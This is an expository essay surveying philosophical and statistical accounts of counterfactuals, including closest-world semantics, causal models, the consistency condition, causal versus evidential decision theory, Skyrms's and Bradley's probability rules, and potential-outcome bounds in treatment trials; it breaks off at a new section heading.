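# Do counterfactuals need an objective basis, or only consistency within and between points of view?

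## Counterfactuals and the two views of what makes them correct

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different, such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge and free action, statisticians use them to define the effect of a treatment, and theories of rational choice rely on them. For example, a person weighing two job offers compares what would happen if they accepted each one. They will accept at most one, so at least half of the comparison is about something that never happens.

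It is hard to see how a counterfactual could be right or wrong. In Stalnaker's (1968) version of the puzzle, many counterfactuals are contingent claims that need evidence, but an investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world. There are two broad responses. On the objective view, a counterfactual is correct because of something independent of who is reasoning, such as the laws of nature, objective chances or causal structure. On the subjective view, counterfactuals are part of the model an agent reasons with, and they need only meet consistency conditions, which require certain beliefs to fit together, within one agent or between several parties.

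### "Did" and "would have"

The standard illustration of how counterfactuals differ from ordinary conditionals is a pair of sentences that Ernest Adams published in 1970, given here as they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. As far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone, so "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false. In the first sentence the speaker adds a supposition to everything already known, including Kennedy's death, while in the second the speaker gives up some of what is known, including his death.

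When we suppose that something had happened differently, it is surprisingly hard to say which facts we should give up. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example "If the match had been struck, it would have lit." A struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen in the room, so the speaker must be holding those facts fixed. But the speaker can't be holding every fact fixed, since one of them is that the match never lit. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. The obvious definition of a cotenable fact is one that would still hold if the match were struck, but that definition is itself a counterfactual.

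The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the condition need not be false. A doctor can say "if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now" as an argument that Jones did take arsenic. This matters for choice because an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know which of the conditions they are considering will turn out false.

Counterfactuals raise three separate questions: what they mean, what makes them true, and which ones a person should consult when choosing. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explicitly separates the first two. It covers meaning and leaves to other entries whether remote possibilities exist on their own or are grounded in what actually exists. Even the meaning is hard to pin down. In Quine's example, it sounds right to say that Caesar, in command in Korea, would have used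 the atom bomb if the discussion is about his brutality, but catapults if it is about his weaponry. This suggests that the conversation helps select which possibilities count.

Of these questions, people most often confuse the third with the others. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist who leans towards the evidential theory defined below, compares the Oswald counterfactual to the word "chair". English speakers roughly agree on what each means, and both are useful for conveying information. If someone says that American GDP would be a bit higher today had Oswald not shot Kennedy, the listener learns that the speaker thinks well of Kennedy's economic policies, or something similar. Neither notion has a uniquely best precise definition. Using such counterfactuals in the normal way doesn't commit anyone to basing decisions on them, so Oesterheld is happy to talk about Oswald as everyone else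 does while denying that they should guide decisions.

Some founders of causal decision theory had already moved away from ordinary counterfactuals. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds that they disagreed about which counterfactuals to use. David Lewis used English counterfactuals on their standard reading. Brian Skyrms used regimented ones, which by stipulation hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences, whether or not English works that way. Once a theorist stipulates what a counterfactual means, native speakers' intuitions about Oswald are much weaker evidence about decisions. But Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the observation that a person facing a major decision rationally asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. Even given Oesterheld's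 point, a theory that drops the ordinary counterfactual still needs a replacement for that question.

### The objective view and its tools

The older of the two standard tools is the closest possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In a passage quoted in Zucchi's *Minimal change conditionals*, Stalnaker proposes taking a world in which the condition is true and which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world", then checking whether the consequent is true there. Lewis's 1973 book opens with an example that Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, uses to introduce the whole tradition. If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over, because they topple over in any world where they have no tails and which resembles ours as closely as the missing tails allow.

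B > A means "if B were so, A would be so". On Lewis's definition, B > A is true at a world w when some world where B and A both hold is closer to w than any world where B holds and A fails. If B holds in no accessible world, B > A counts as true by default. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest B-world, while Lewis allowed ties. They therefore disagree about a case from Quine. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? Lewis thought neither counterfactual was true, while Stalnaker thought that one of them must be, but that the vagueness of similarity leaves it indeterminate which.

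The account depends on what "close" means, and it can't mean everyday similarity. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would plausibly have been a nuclear war, yet a world where the button short-circuits and little else changes is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered with a ranked list of criteria for closeness, which allows small miracles (minor local breaches of natural law) in order to preserve a long stretch of exactly matching history. Critics found the list overcomplicated, and Alan Hájek objected that science has no use for a notion of similarity. Lewis had conceded from the start that closeness is vague and that context fixes it only within rough limits.

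Closest-world semantics defines when a counterfactual is true relative to an ordering of worlds, but it doesn't specify what determines the ordering. The resulting counterfactuals are objective if laws and particular facts determine it, and much less so if a speaker's interests do. The formalism is the same in both cases, so although closest-world semantics is usually taught as the objective account, it doesn't by itself make counterfactuals objective.

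The newer tool is the causal model. It consists of variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. A case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* takes from Briggs makes a good small example. A captain decides whether to order a soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the soldier is perfectly loyal and a very good shot. Two equations describe this:

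shot := order
death := shot

The sign ":=" marks a direction, from cause on the right to effect on the left. If the captain gave no order, we can work out what would have happened had the soldier shot by replacing the equation for "shot" with the value "yes" and running the remaining equation forward. The prisoner dies, and the captain still has not given the order. Someone who instead learns that the soldier shot leaves both equations alone and concludes that the captain must have ordered it, because observing an effect, unlike intervening to produce it, lets us infer its cause. The Oswald pair differs in much the same way. With "did", we reason back from Kennedy's death to another killer, while with "would have", we no longer assume the death, because it is downstream of the change.

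Causal models avoid the vagueness of similarity because their equations give a definite answer, but they inherit a version of Goodman's circle. The equation "shot := order" presumably means that the soldier would shoot if the captain gave the order, however the order came about, which is itself a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether structural equations can, or must, be understood in terms that are free of counterfactuals.

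The procedure works equally well on a model in somebody's head. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses one set of equations to represent how things are and a variable, M, to represent the agent's subjective model of those equations, which may be wrong. A defender of the objective view holds that there is always something for M to match, but a subjectivist can use the same framework and deny this for at least some counterfactuals.

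### The subjective view and the analogy with probability

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the decision theorist Abram Demski explains the subjective view by analogy with the history of probability. For inventing the probability axioms, it was more productive to treat degrees of belief as a matter of opinion and write down the few constraints that any reasonable opinion has to meet, such as that the probability of not-A is one minus the probability of A. Someone who is 70% sure of rain may be badly informed, but if they are also 70% sure of no rain, their beliefs are incoherent whatever the weather. Asking which degrees of belief are objectively correct in each situation would have led the inventors astray. Demski suggests that theorists have made the same mistake about counterfactuals by looking for the correct procedure instead of the coherence constraints.

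Subjectivists can use an older proposal from Adams. He held that a counterfactual is assertable to the degree that its consequent was probable given its condition, according to the beliefs the agent had before learning that the condition was false. Philosophers of science have a parallel proposal that uses objective chances instead of the agent's beliefs. Applied to Oswald, Adams's version works well for someone who thinks back to the morning of the assassination, when it was improbable that anyone would kill Kennedy given that Oswald would not. It works less well for someone who heard first that Kennedy was dead and only later that Oswald had killed him. In between, that person was certain that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did, so the "would have" sentence comes out as assertable as the "did" sentence. The subjectivist therefore has to say which earlier state of belief counts, and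 defenders of the chance version similarly have to say which moment's chances count.

Demski distinguishes the idea that counterfactuals are "subjective" from the idea that they are "constructed rather than real", and compares them to utility functions, which economists and decision theorists use to represent preferences numerically. No utility function fits actual human preferences very well, but people find the notion useful when they try to work out what they would want on reflection. Using it changes how they go about wanting things, which in turn changes the theory, so people have, in Demski's phrase, "invented, not discovered" what they wanted. Counterfactuals might likewise be a device worth fitting to one's best model of the world, or worth abandoning if a better device turns up.

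"Subjective" and "constructed" are more distinct than they may seem. If counterfactuals are subjective, two agents may hold different ones without either being in error. Calling counterfactuals constructed is a claim about their origin, and it is compatible with agents having very little room to differ. For example, people constructed the rules of chess, but a player who moves a rook diagonally is still wrong.

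### The matching condition

If only coherence constrains counterfactuals, someone has to say what coherence requires. Demski begins with a single axiom. Write C(A|B) for the counterfactual "if B were so, A would be so", the same thing as B > A above. Then:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

The matching condition requires a counterfactual about an action that was actually taken to give the outcome that actually happened. This condition allows a subjective counterfactual to be wrong. For example, an agent who believes that pressing a button would ring a bell is wrong if the agent presses it and hears nothing. An agent can test a counterfactual about one of its own actions by taking that action.

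Since Lewis, logicians have called this principle centering. Weak centering means that no world is closer to a given world than that world is to itself. So if B is true at the actual world, the actual world is among the closest B-worlds, and whatever holds at all the closest B-worlds also holds at the actual world. This is Demski's axiom. Strong centering adds that no other world is as close to a given world as that world is to itself, which lets us infer B > A whenever A and B are both true. Some people object to this inference. "The coin was flipped and landed heads, so if it had been flipped it would have landed heads" sounds strange, and Jonathan Bennett, among others, preferred to keep only weak centering. Lewis and Stalnaker both accepted the inference and attributed the strangeness to conversational norms. The logic of causal counterfactuals in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal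 Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) validates weak centering but not strong centering.

In causal statistics the principle goes by "consistency". Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), credit it to James Robins and write it as

(X = x) ⇒ (Yₓ = Y),

where Yₓ is the value that Y would have had, had X been x. If an experimenter sets a condition to the value it already had, the response should not change. In a causal model one can prove this. Deleting the equation for X and substituting the value that the equation was producing anyway leaves every other equation with the same inputs, hence the same outputs. Other statisticians have treated consistency as a substantive assumption, one that rules out side effects of the treatment. Pearl replies in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no such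 restriction.

The statisticians' formula is an equation, so it seems to correspond to strong centering and to require more than Demski does. But the two requirements are equivalent if every condition has one definite counterfactual outcome. If B and A are both true, definiteness means that either B > A or B > not-A. If B > not-A, the matching condition would imply not-A, because B is true. But A is true, so B > A. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* explains that Gibbard and Harper derive their version from the same two assumptions. Apart from ties, then, philosophers of language, statisticians and Demski all use the same principle.

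The matching condition has exceptions, or at least cases where it seems to fail. In one version of the captain example, the captain gave the order, the soldier shot and the prisoner died. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, the prisoner would have died even without the order, because the soldier is a good shot. The soldier did shoot, so the matching condition implies that the prisoner would have died without the order. That is false, because the soldier is loyal and would have held fire. In the two equations, setting "shot" to the value it already had changes no fact, but it deletes the link from order to shot, and the inner counterfactual is then evaluated without that link. So the condition is safe for plain outcomes but not when the outcome is itself a counterfactual.

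*Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) also questions how the consistency rule handles plain outcomes. If someone scored high on a test, the rule predicts that they would score high again on a retest. The paper considers it at least as reasonable to expect an average score, so it weakens the rule to constrain only the distribution of outcomes. This seems to change the subject somewhat, since a retest is a new event and not the original one replayed. But the example does show that the strict rule holds luck fixed along with the other facts.

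A larger limitation is that the matching condition doesn't constrain counterfactuals about actions nobody takes. In Lewis's picture, it fixes the actual world's place in the ordering but leaves the order of the other worlds open. An agent who never presses the button satisfies the condition whether they believe that pressing it would ring a bell or release a tiger. This matters little on the objective view, where matching is only a by-product of a much larger body of truths about what would happen, but it is the main problem for a subjectivist. Demski calls a theory with little beyond this condition "permissive" and rejects it as too permissive.

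One can measure how much the condition leaves open. Let P be the agent's degrees of belief, and suppose the agent is certain neither of B nor of its negation. With definite outcomes, "B and (B > A)" is true in just the same cases as "B and A", so the two have equal probability. Dividing both by P(B) gives the equality that Fusco discusses:

P(B > A | B) = P(A | B).

Conditional on B being done, belief in the counterfactual has to equal ordinary conditional belief. The agent's overall belief in the counterfactual is an average of two parts,

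P(B > A) = P(B) · P(A | B) + P(not-B) · P(B > A | not-B),

and the matching condition says nothing about the last factor, the probability that A would have followed had B been done, given that it wasn't. If P(B > A) is to differ from P(A | B), the whole difference has to come from there.

### Two rules of choice

The two main theories of rational choice differ over exactly these two probabilities. Let a be an action, let s range over the states of the world that matter to the agent, and let u(a, s) be how good it is to do a in state s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action with the highest conditional expectation:

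V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

This is the value the agent expects on learning that a is done. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the action with the highest counterfactual expectation:

U(a) = Σ P(a > s) · u(a, s), summed over all states s.

This is the value the agent expects that a would bring if it were done. The usual version of the theory holds fixed whatever the action does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are good news, with efficacious acts, which bring good results. The two usually coincide, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on an earlier forecast of the choice.

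The formula for CDT assumes that each action has a definite outcome in the sense used above. Lewis did not believe this, so he replaced the outcomes with the chances that each action would give them. Demski uses the term "CDT" even more broadly, for any theory that uses a notion of counterfactual distinct from conditional probability, whether or not it involves physical causation.

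## A coin never tossed and a patient already treated

The matching condition doesn't limit counterfactuals about actions nobody takes, so if anything settles them, it must be something else. Suppose a fair coin stays in its owner's pocket all day. If the owner had tossed it at noon, would it have landed heads?

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that in cases like this it is false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. If the owner had tossed it, it might have landed tails, and Hájek takes this to rule out the claim that it would have landed heads. In Lewis's terms, the coin lands heads in some of the closest worlds where it is tossed and tails in others, but "it would have landed heads" is true only if it lands heads in all of them. Similarly, if a lottery was never held, it is false of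 each ticket that it would have won.

Even in a deterministic world, a counterfactual about an untossed coin has a definite answer only if the speaker specifies the condition much more finely than anyone ever does. The laws and the exact state of the world at noon would fix everything that follows, but "if the owner had tossed the coin" doesn't describe an exact state. It leaves open how hard the owner would have flicked it, and different flicks give different results. Hájek gives the example of a trip to the pub that you did not take. Nothing makes it true that you would have walked in 17 milliseconds after a given second rather than 18, and a difference that small can affect which children people later conceive.

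In other work Hájek uses the argument to conclude that, if physics is chancy, most ordinary counterfactuals are false. A cup that someone lets go of would then have a minute chance of not falling, so "if I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false. The 2024 paper relies only on the milder claim about chances nowhere near 0 or 1. Followers of Stalnaker would say "indeterminate" where Hájek says "false", as Stalnaker did about Bizet and Verdi. Hájek accepts either verdict, since on both the counterfactual isn't true.

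The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with how people use counterfactuals. Someone who turned down a ticket in a million-ticket lottery is almost certain that they would have lost. If "I would have lost" is false, and they know Hájek's argument, they should be almost certain that it is false. Bradley, in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals*, criticizes Lewis's truth conditions for making many highly probable conditionals false. The near certainty looks reasonable whatever the right truth conditions are, and a theory of counterfactuals should explain it.

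### What a decision rule needs

Indeterminacy is a serious problem for the CDT formula given above, which weights the value of each outcome by the agent's degree of belief that the action would bring it about. Gallow illustrates this with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose nothing settles how the coin would land. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. An agent who knows this gives both probability zero, so the formula values the bet at zero. Declining is also worth zero, so the rule permits a bet that is certain to lose at least $99.

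Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, avoid this result by assuming definite outcomes. They need this assumption because their formula uses the probability that the coin would land heads and the probability that it would land tails. On the indeterminate reading, it is true that the coin would land either heads or tails, but it is not true that it would land heads, nor that it would land tails. Lewis's version, which uses chances instead, values the bet at half of −$99 plus half of −$100, or −$99.50, and so does Skyrms's. Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, who developed causal decision theory further, allow even the chances to be indeterminate.

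Hájek finds the same gap in ethics. Suppose a psychopath considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin. If he did, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would, so a moral theory that ranks acts by what would happen understates how bad the act is. The bettor and the moralist both need facts about the coin's chances, but not a fact about how it would land.

### Expected chances and an imaginary expert

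Skyrms proposed in 1980 that a person's credence (degree of belief) in "if A were so, C would be so" should equal the chance they expect C to have given A. If they are unsure what that chance is, they should average the possible values, weighting each by how probable they think it is. Richard Bradley calls this Skyrms's Thesis.

An example shows how the result differs from an ordinary conditional probability. A coin is either fair or two-headed, and you give each possibility a credence of 0.5. Somebody else decides whether to toss it, and tosses it with probability 0.9 if it is fair and 0.1 if it is two-headed. Your conditional probability of heads given a toss is

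P(heads | toss) = (0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1 · 1) / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.55,

while the chance of heads that you expect is

0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75.

The first figure is lower because news of a toss is evidence that the coin is the fair one. Supposing a toss, by contrast, doesn't change which coin it is. If you then learn that there was no toss, your credence that the coin is two-headed rises to 0.9, and the expected chance of heads becomes

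0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.95.

So you should be 95% confident that the coin would have landed heads. These figures fit the averaging formula given with the matching condition, since a toss has probability 0.5 overall and 0.5 · 0.55 + 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.75. The matching condition determines the 0.55 but not the 0.95, which comes from Skyrms's Thesis. The thesis also explains how evidence from the actual world can bear on the counterfactual, because anyone who doubts the 95% can examine both sides of the coin. In this example, the tosser is someone else. It is more controversial whether the two figures may also differ for an agent's own act.

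Skyrms used the chances as they stood before the event, which causes trouble with an example from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on heads, someone tosses a fair coin, and it lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems plainly true, since your bet would not have affected the toss. But the earlier chance of winning given a bet was one half, and one head is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair, so Skyrms's rule apparently keeps your credence in that conditional at one half. Dorothy Edgington pointed out that dismissing the intuition as an error licenses magical thinking. Someone who wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets could say "if I hadn't rubbed my rabbit's foot, I would have lost", and the rule would make this 99.99% probable.

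Edgington's repair was to update the earlier chances on later facts, provided that those facts are causally independent of the condition. The proviso is needed when, for example, Jim makes a fortune by investing in housing instead of ostrich futures, which do badly. Without it, we could hold fixed that he made a fortune and conclude, absurdly, that he would have made one if he had invested in ostrich futures. But the proviso also excludes facts that we want to keep. When someone has tossed a coin and it has landed heads, that result is not causally independent of the toss, so we can't use it to assess "if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads".

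Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, replaces the chances with the beliefs of an imaginary "Expert". Expert reasons without mistakes and knows, at each moment, everything that it is physically possible to have learned by then. This covers most of the past but not the results of future chance events. It also excludes laws of nature and counterfactuals, which Expert has to infer like everyone else. One's credence in a counterfactual should equal the conditional credence one expects Expert to have now:

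P(A > C) = Σ P(Ex = π) · π(C | A), summed over the belief functions π that Expert might have.

In the example with two possible coins, Expert knows which coin it is, so the rule gives 0.75 and then 0.95, as before. In Morgenbesser's case, Expert has seen the coin land heads and is certain that a bet on heads would have won, so you should be too. In Jim's case, Expert knows that ostrich futures did badly and that Jim didn't buy any, so she gives no credence to the claim that he would have made a fortune from them.

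The rule uses Expert's conditional beliefs because, for Expert, other people's actions are not evidence about the background facts. An ordinary observer who hears that a shrewd investor has bought ostrich futures concludes that they are probably a good investment. Expert already knows the state of the market and learns nothing. So her credence in A > C is the same whether or not she assumes A, which gives

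P(A > C) = P(A > C | A) = P(C | A).

The second equality follows from the matching condition and definite outcomes, as shown earlier. Bradley cites modus ponens alone for it, but modus ponens shows only that P(A > C | A) is no greater than P(C | A). Showing that it is no smaller requires the inference from "A and C" to A > C. Hájek questions that inference, so a sceptic about counterfactual facts can resist the argument at this step.

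*Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities* (Santorio 2025) also rejects Skyrms's Thesis but still uses chances. It holds that the probability of "if A had happened, C would have happened" equals the chance of C on the counterfactual supposition that A, which may differ from the chance of C conditional on A. That may well be correct, but it explains one counterfactual notion in terms of another, so it is less help to someone who wants to know what counterfactuals rest on.

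Expert's view falls between the objective and subjective positions. Bradley calls Expert's probabilities objective only because everyone's credences should aim at them, and denies that this makes them independent of minds or judgment. People with different evidence can reasonably give different credences to the same counterfactual, but they are all estimating the same probability. Much depends on how Expert draws inferences from what she knows, which Bradley leaves open.

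### The triviality results

The triviality results, which began with a proof Lewis published in 1976, challenge any rule that equates the probability of a conditional with a conditional probability. They primarily concern "did" conditionals, but they also threaten Bradley's Expert, whose credence in a counterfactual equals her conditional credence.

A single coin illustrates the problem. Suppose that "if someone tossed the coin, it landed heads" is true at some possible worlds and false at others, and that it is true at some world where nobody tossed the coin. Now take a person who divides their credence equally between that world and a world where someone tossed the coin and it landed tails. Their conditional probability of heads given a toss is zero, because the coin landed tails in the only one of their worlds where it was tossed. But the conditional is true at one of their two worlds,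 so its probability is one half. Bradley's general version of the argument shows that such cases arise in any language that isn't trivially simple, assuming that conditionals are true or false at each world, that their probability is the probability of the worlds where they are true, and that any distribution of credence over worlds is permissible.

Lewis concluded that the equation is false as a claim about rational belief. In response to the results, Skyrms presented his thesis as being about how assertable counterfactuals are, not how probable they are. Edgington and Allan Gibbard concluded instead that conditionals don't state facts and so have no ordinary truth conditions. But if a conditional states nothing that could be true, it is hard to see how modus ponens could take us from "if A, then C" and A to the fact that C.

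Bradley keeps the equation and a form of truth conditions, but gives up the assumption that meaning and belief can vary independently. He treats the content of a sentence as a set of lists of worlds instead of a set of single worlds. In the coin case, each list has two entries, the actual world and the world that is actual on the supposition that the coin is tossed. The conditional is true of a list if the coin lands heads in the second entry. A rational person's credences about the second entry must agree with their conditional credences about the first. The person above breaks this rule by regarding tails as the only possible result of a toss while giving half their credence to a list on which a toss yields heads.

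With natural assumptions about counterfactual supposition, the same model also yields Skyrms's Thesis. By 2021 Bradley regarded the controversy as resolved. The solution should appeal to subjectivists, because the new restriction is a consistency condition on beliefs and doesn't require a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. *Humean supervenience and multidimensional semantics* (2014) shows that the model is also compatible with an austere version of the objective view, in which conditionals and chances depend entirely on non-modal facts, which are facts about what happens and not about what could or must happen.

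### Who would have recovered anyway?

Once Expert knows that nobody tossed the coin, her other beliefs don't by themselves imply a conditional credence for heads given a toss. She can still work one out from the coin, because tossing a coin doesn't change which coin it is. Bradley gives the same reason in the investment example, where the thing that decides the outcome doesn't depend on the action. A patient's recovery does depend on the treatment, so the same method doesn't work in the patient's case.

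Suppose that in a very large randomised trial, 60% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without. Statisticians say each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), whether the patient would recover if treated, and Y(0), whether the same patient would recover if untreated. We observe only one of the two for each patient. What share of patients would recover only if treated?

It is tempting to answer 10%, the difference between the two rates. But both of the following populations would produce exactly the same trial results:

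| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only if treated | 10% | 50% |
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 0% |

In population A the drug helps a few people and harms nobody. In population B it saves half of all patients and keeps another 40% from recovering. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the general limits. With p for the recovery rate under treatment and q for the rate without it, the share who would recover only if treated lies between

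max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q),

which here means between 10% and 50%. The share whom the treatment harms is always smaller by p − q, so it lies between 0% and 40%.

The range is just as wide for somebody who has already taken the drug and recovered. Such patients make up 60% of the treated group, so the probability that one of them would not have recovered otherwise is between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17% and 83%. A larger trial doesn't narrow this range, because we calculated it as if we knew both recovery rates exactly. The range shrinks to a point only if everybody or nobody recovers under one of the treatments.

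An added assumption can determine the share of patients who benefit. If the drug never harms anyone, which statisticians call monotonicity, the share is exactly 10%. If the two potential outcomes are independent, it is 0.6 · 0.5 = 30%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists the "no harm" condition as an assumption, not a possible experiment, because no trial can measure the share of patients harmed, which the condition sets to zero.

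Other data can still show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose that outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug and 90% of them recover, while 70% of those who decline it recover. If the trial drew on the same kind of patients, we can work out how each group would do with the treatment it didn't choose. The overall recovery rate of 60% under treatment is the average of 90% and the rate for treated people who would have declined, so that rate must be 30%. In the same way, the rate for untreated people who would have chosen the drug is 30%. If we apply the limits to each group separately and average the results, between 30% and 50% of patients benefit and between 20% and 40% are harmed, so the "no harm" assumption is false even though it was consistent with the trial.

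These data also help a doctor who has no interest in potential outcomes. If everyone is treated, 60% recover, but if patients get the option they choose, 80% do. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove that data from outside a trial raise the lower limit on harm exactly when they allow better treatment decisions by ordinary standards. Their reply to critics, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), shows that, in general, the two ways of analysing harm always agree about whether there is harm.

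### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that this way of thinking is metaphysical. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that he called the table listing both potential outcomes for each patient a "metaphysical array", because nobody can ever observe both entries in a row. The textbook accepts the criticism for the joint distribution, meaning how the two columns match up, but not for each column alone. This seems right, because the 60% and the 50% are testable, so an experiment could refute some of the table's consequences.

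Dawid and Senn think that potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the entire future. Even then, they argue, doctors lack the information to use potential outcomes and have to rely on probabilities. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid denies that the future is determined, particularly where it may depend on what he does. He also distinguishes counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which are forecasts of what will happen if one takes an action. A doctor choosing a treatment needs hypotheticals, and the two recovery rates provide them.

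Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, disagrees. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) traces the dispute to Pearl's view that any probabilistic causal model can be turned into a meaningful deterministic one by adding unobserved variables. If Pearl is right, each treated patient has some hidden feature that settles whether they would have recovered untreated, whereas for Dawid there may be only a chance that they would have, and no fact about it, as with the untossed fair coin. Beckers offers a way to evaluate counterfactuals when no realistic deterministic extension of the model exists, so one can reject Pearl's view without giving up on counterfactuals.

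None of this matters to a doctor who only wants as many patients as possible to recover. It starts to matter if the doctor cares about harm as such. Suppose that a regulator considers each patient harmed twice as bad as each patient helped is good, and write h for the share harmed. The share helped is h + 0.1, so the drug's net value is

(h + 0.1) − 2h = 0.1 − h.

The regulator should approve the drug if it harms fewer than 10% of patients and reject it if it harms more, but the trial data are consistent with any rate from 0% to 40%. The regulator's decision depends on a counterfactual utility, which is a utility that depends on what would have happened as well as on what did.

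Sarvet and Stensrud raise two problems for policies based on counterfactual utilities. A regulator who rejects the drug accepts ten fewer recoveries per hundred patients, and where the outcome is death, such policies will in general let more people die. Patients also almost never find out which type they are, so nobody can check afterwards how well a policy did by its own standard. They argue that basing public policy on such utilities forces everyone to conform to an unverifiable metaphysics, though they say they are not promoting either approach. Dawid and Senn go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

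Other critics had argued that counterfactual utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil gave an example in which a player chooses between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If being saved by the second gun counts for only half as much as being saved by the first, and the two outcomes are independent, the player should choose the deadlier gun. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the same numbers look reasonable in other settings. Cash bail might prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who particularly wants to avoid harm by the state could sensibly refuse to impose bail.

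Their main result is that preferences based on counterfactual utilities satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for coherent preferences under risk. This requires the preferences to rank complete sets of potential outcomes, and violations can appear if one looks only at what actually happened. The result answers the charge of incoherence but not Dawid's objection, because coherent preferences about something are no evidence that it exists.

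Koch and colleagues also concede that data usually can't determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility. The exceptions are additive utilities, which add up a separate term for each potential outcome and so ignore how the outcomes are paired within each patient. A regulator who weighs harm and benefit equally has an additive utility, since h cancels and leaves the drug's net value at 0.1. But with only two treatments, every additive utility ranks them as some ordinary utility would. Counterfactual outcomes can therefore change the regulator's choice between approval and rejection only through a non-additive utility, whose expected value the trial may be unable to determine. With three or more treatments, additive utilities can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would.

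### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Until recently, most researchers assumed that experiments could never sample counterfactual quantities directly. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the usual reason, that nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, show that experiments can still sample some of these quantities directly despite this limit.

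An ordinary trial assigns treatment at random, so we don't learn what each patient would have chosen. But an experimenter can record each patient's choice before randomising. Some patients who wanted the drug then go without it, and their recovery rate shows how people who choose the drug would do without it. In the example above, this trial would directly measure the 30% that we had to deduce. Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe experiments that change the input to only one part of a system. To learn whether an automated speeding-ticket system is biased against red cars, auditors can recolour the cars in its video footage. The drivers and everyone around them have already reacted to the real colour, so any change in the tickets comes from the system's response to colour.

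They assume that each person or case can go through each causal process only once. From this they derive that the best possible experiment can sample a combination of counterfactual outcomes if and only if no variable has to respond to two different settings in the same case. For example, no experiment can jointly sample a patient's recovery with treatment and the same patient's recovery without it, because these are the same variable under two settings.

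The counterfactual quantities that experiments can measure are useful for making decisions. In one of their simulations, a person tries to stay within a daily limit on social media by choosing between phone and desktop, while the platform exploits the person's habits. They succeed on 65% of days by following their inclination and on 70% by choosing at random. If they note their inclination first and learn which device works best given that inclination, they succeed on 75%. If they log in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear before settling on a device for the evening, they succeed on 80%. A sequel, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), examines which further counterfactual quantities such data can determine or bound.

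For the original trial, however, the range from 10% to 50% remains. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating a causal model into two parts, one that fixes the effects of interventions and is typically testable, and one that specifies how the potential outcomes relate to one another. The analyst chooses the second part, and no experiment can refute the choice. A subjectivist can accept this. An objectivist has to say either that there is a true figure that no experiment could find, or that in a chancy world there is no such figure.

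## A bet on the laws of nature

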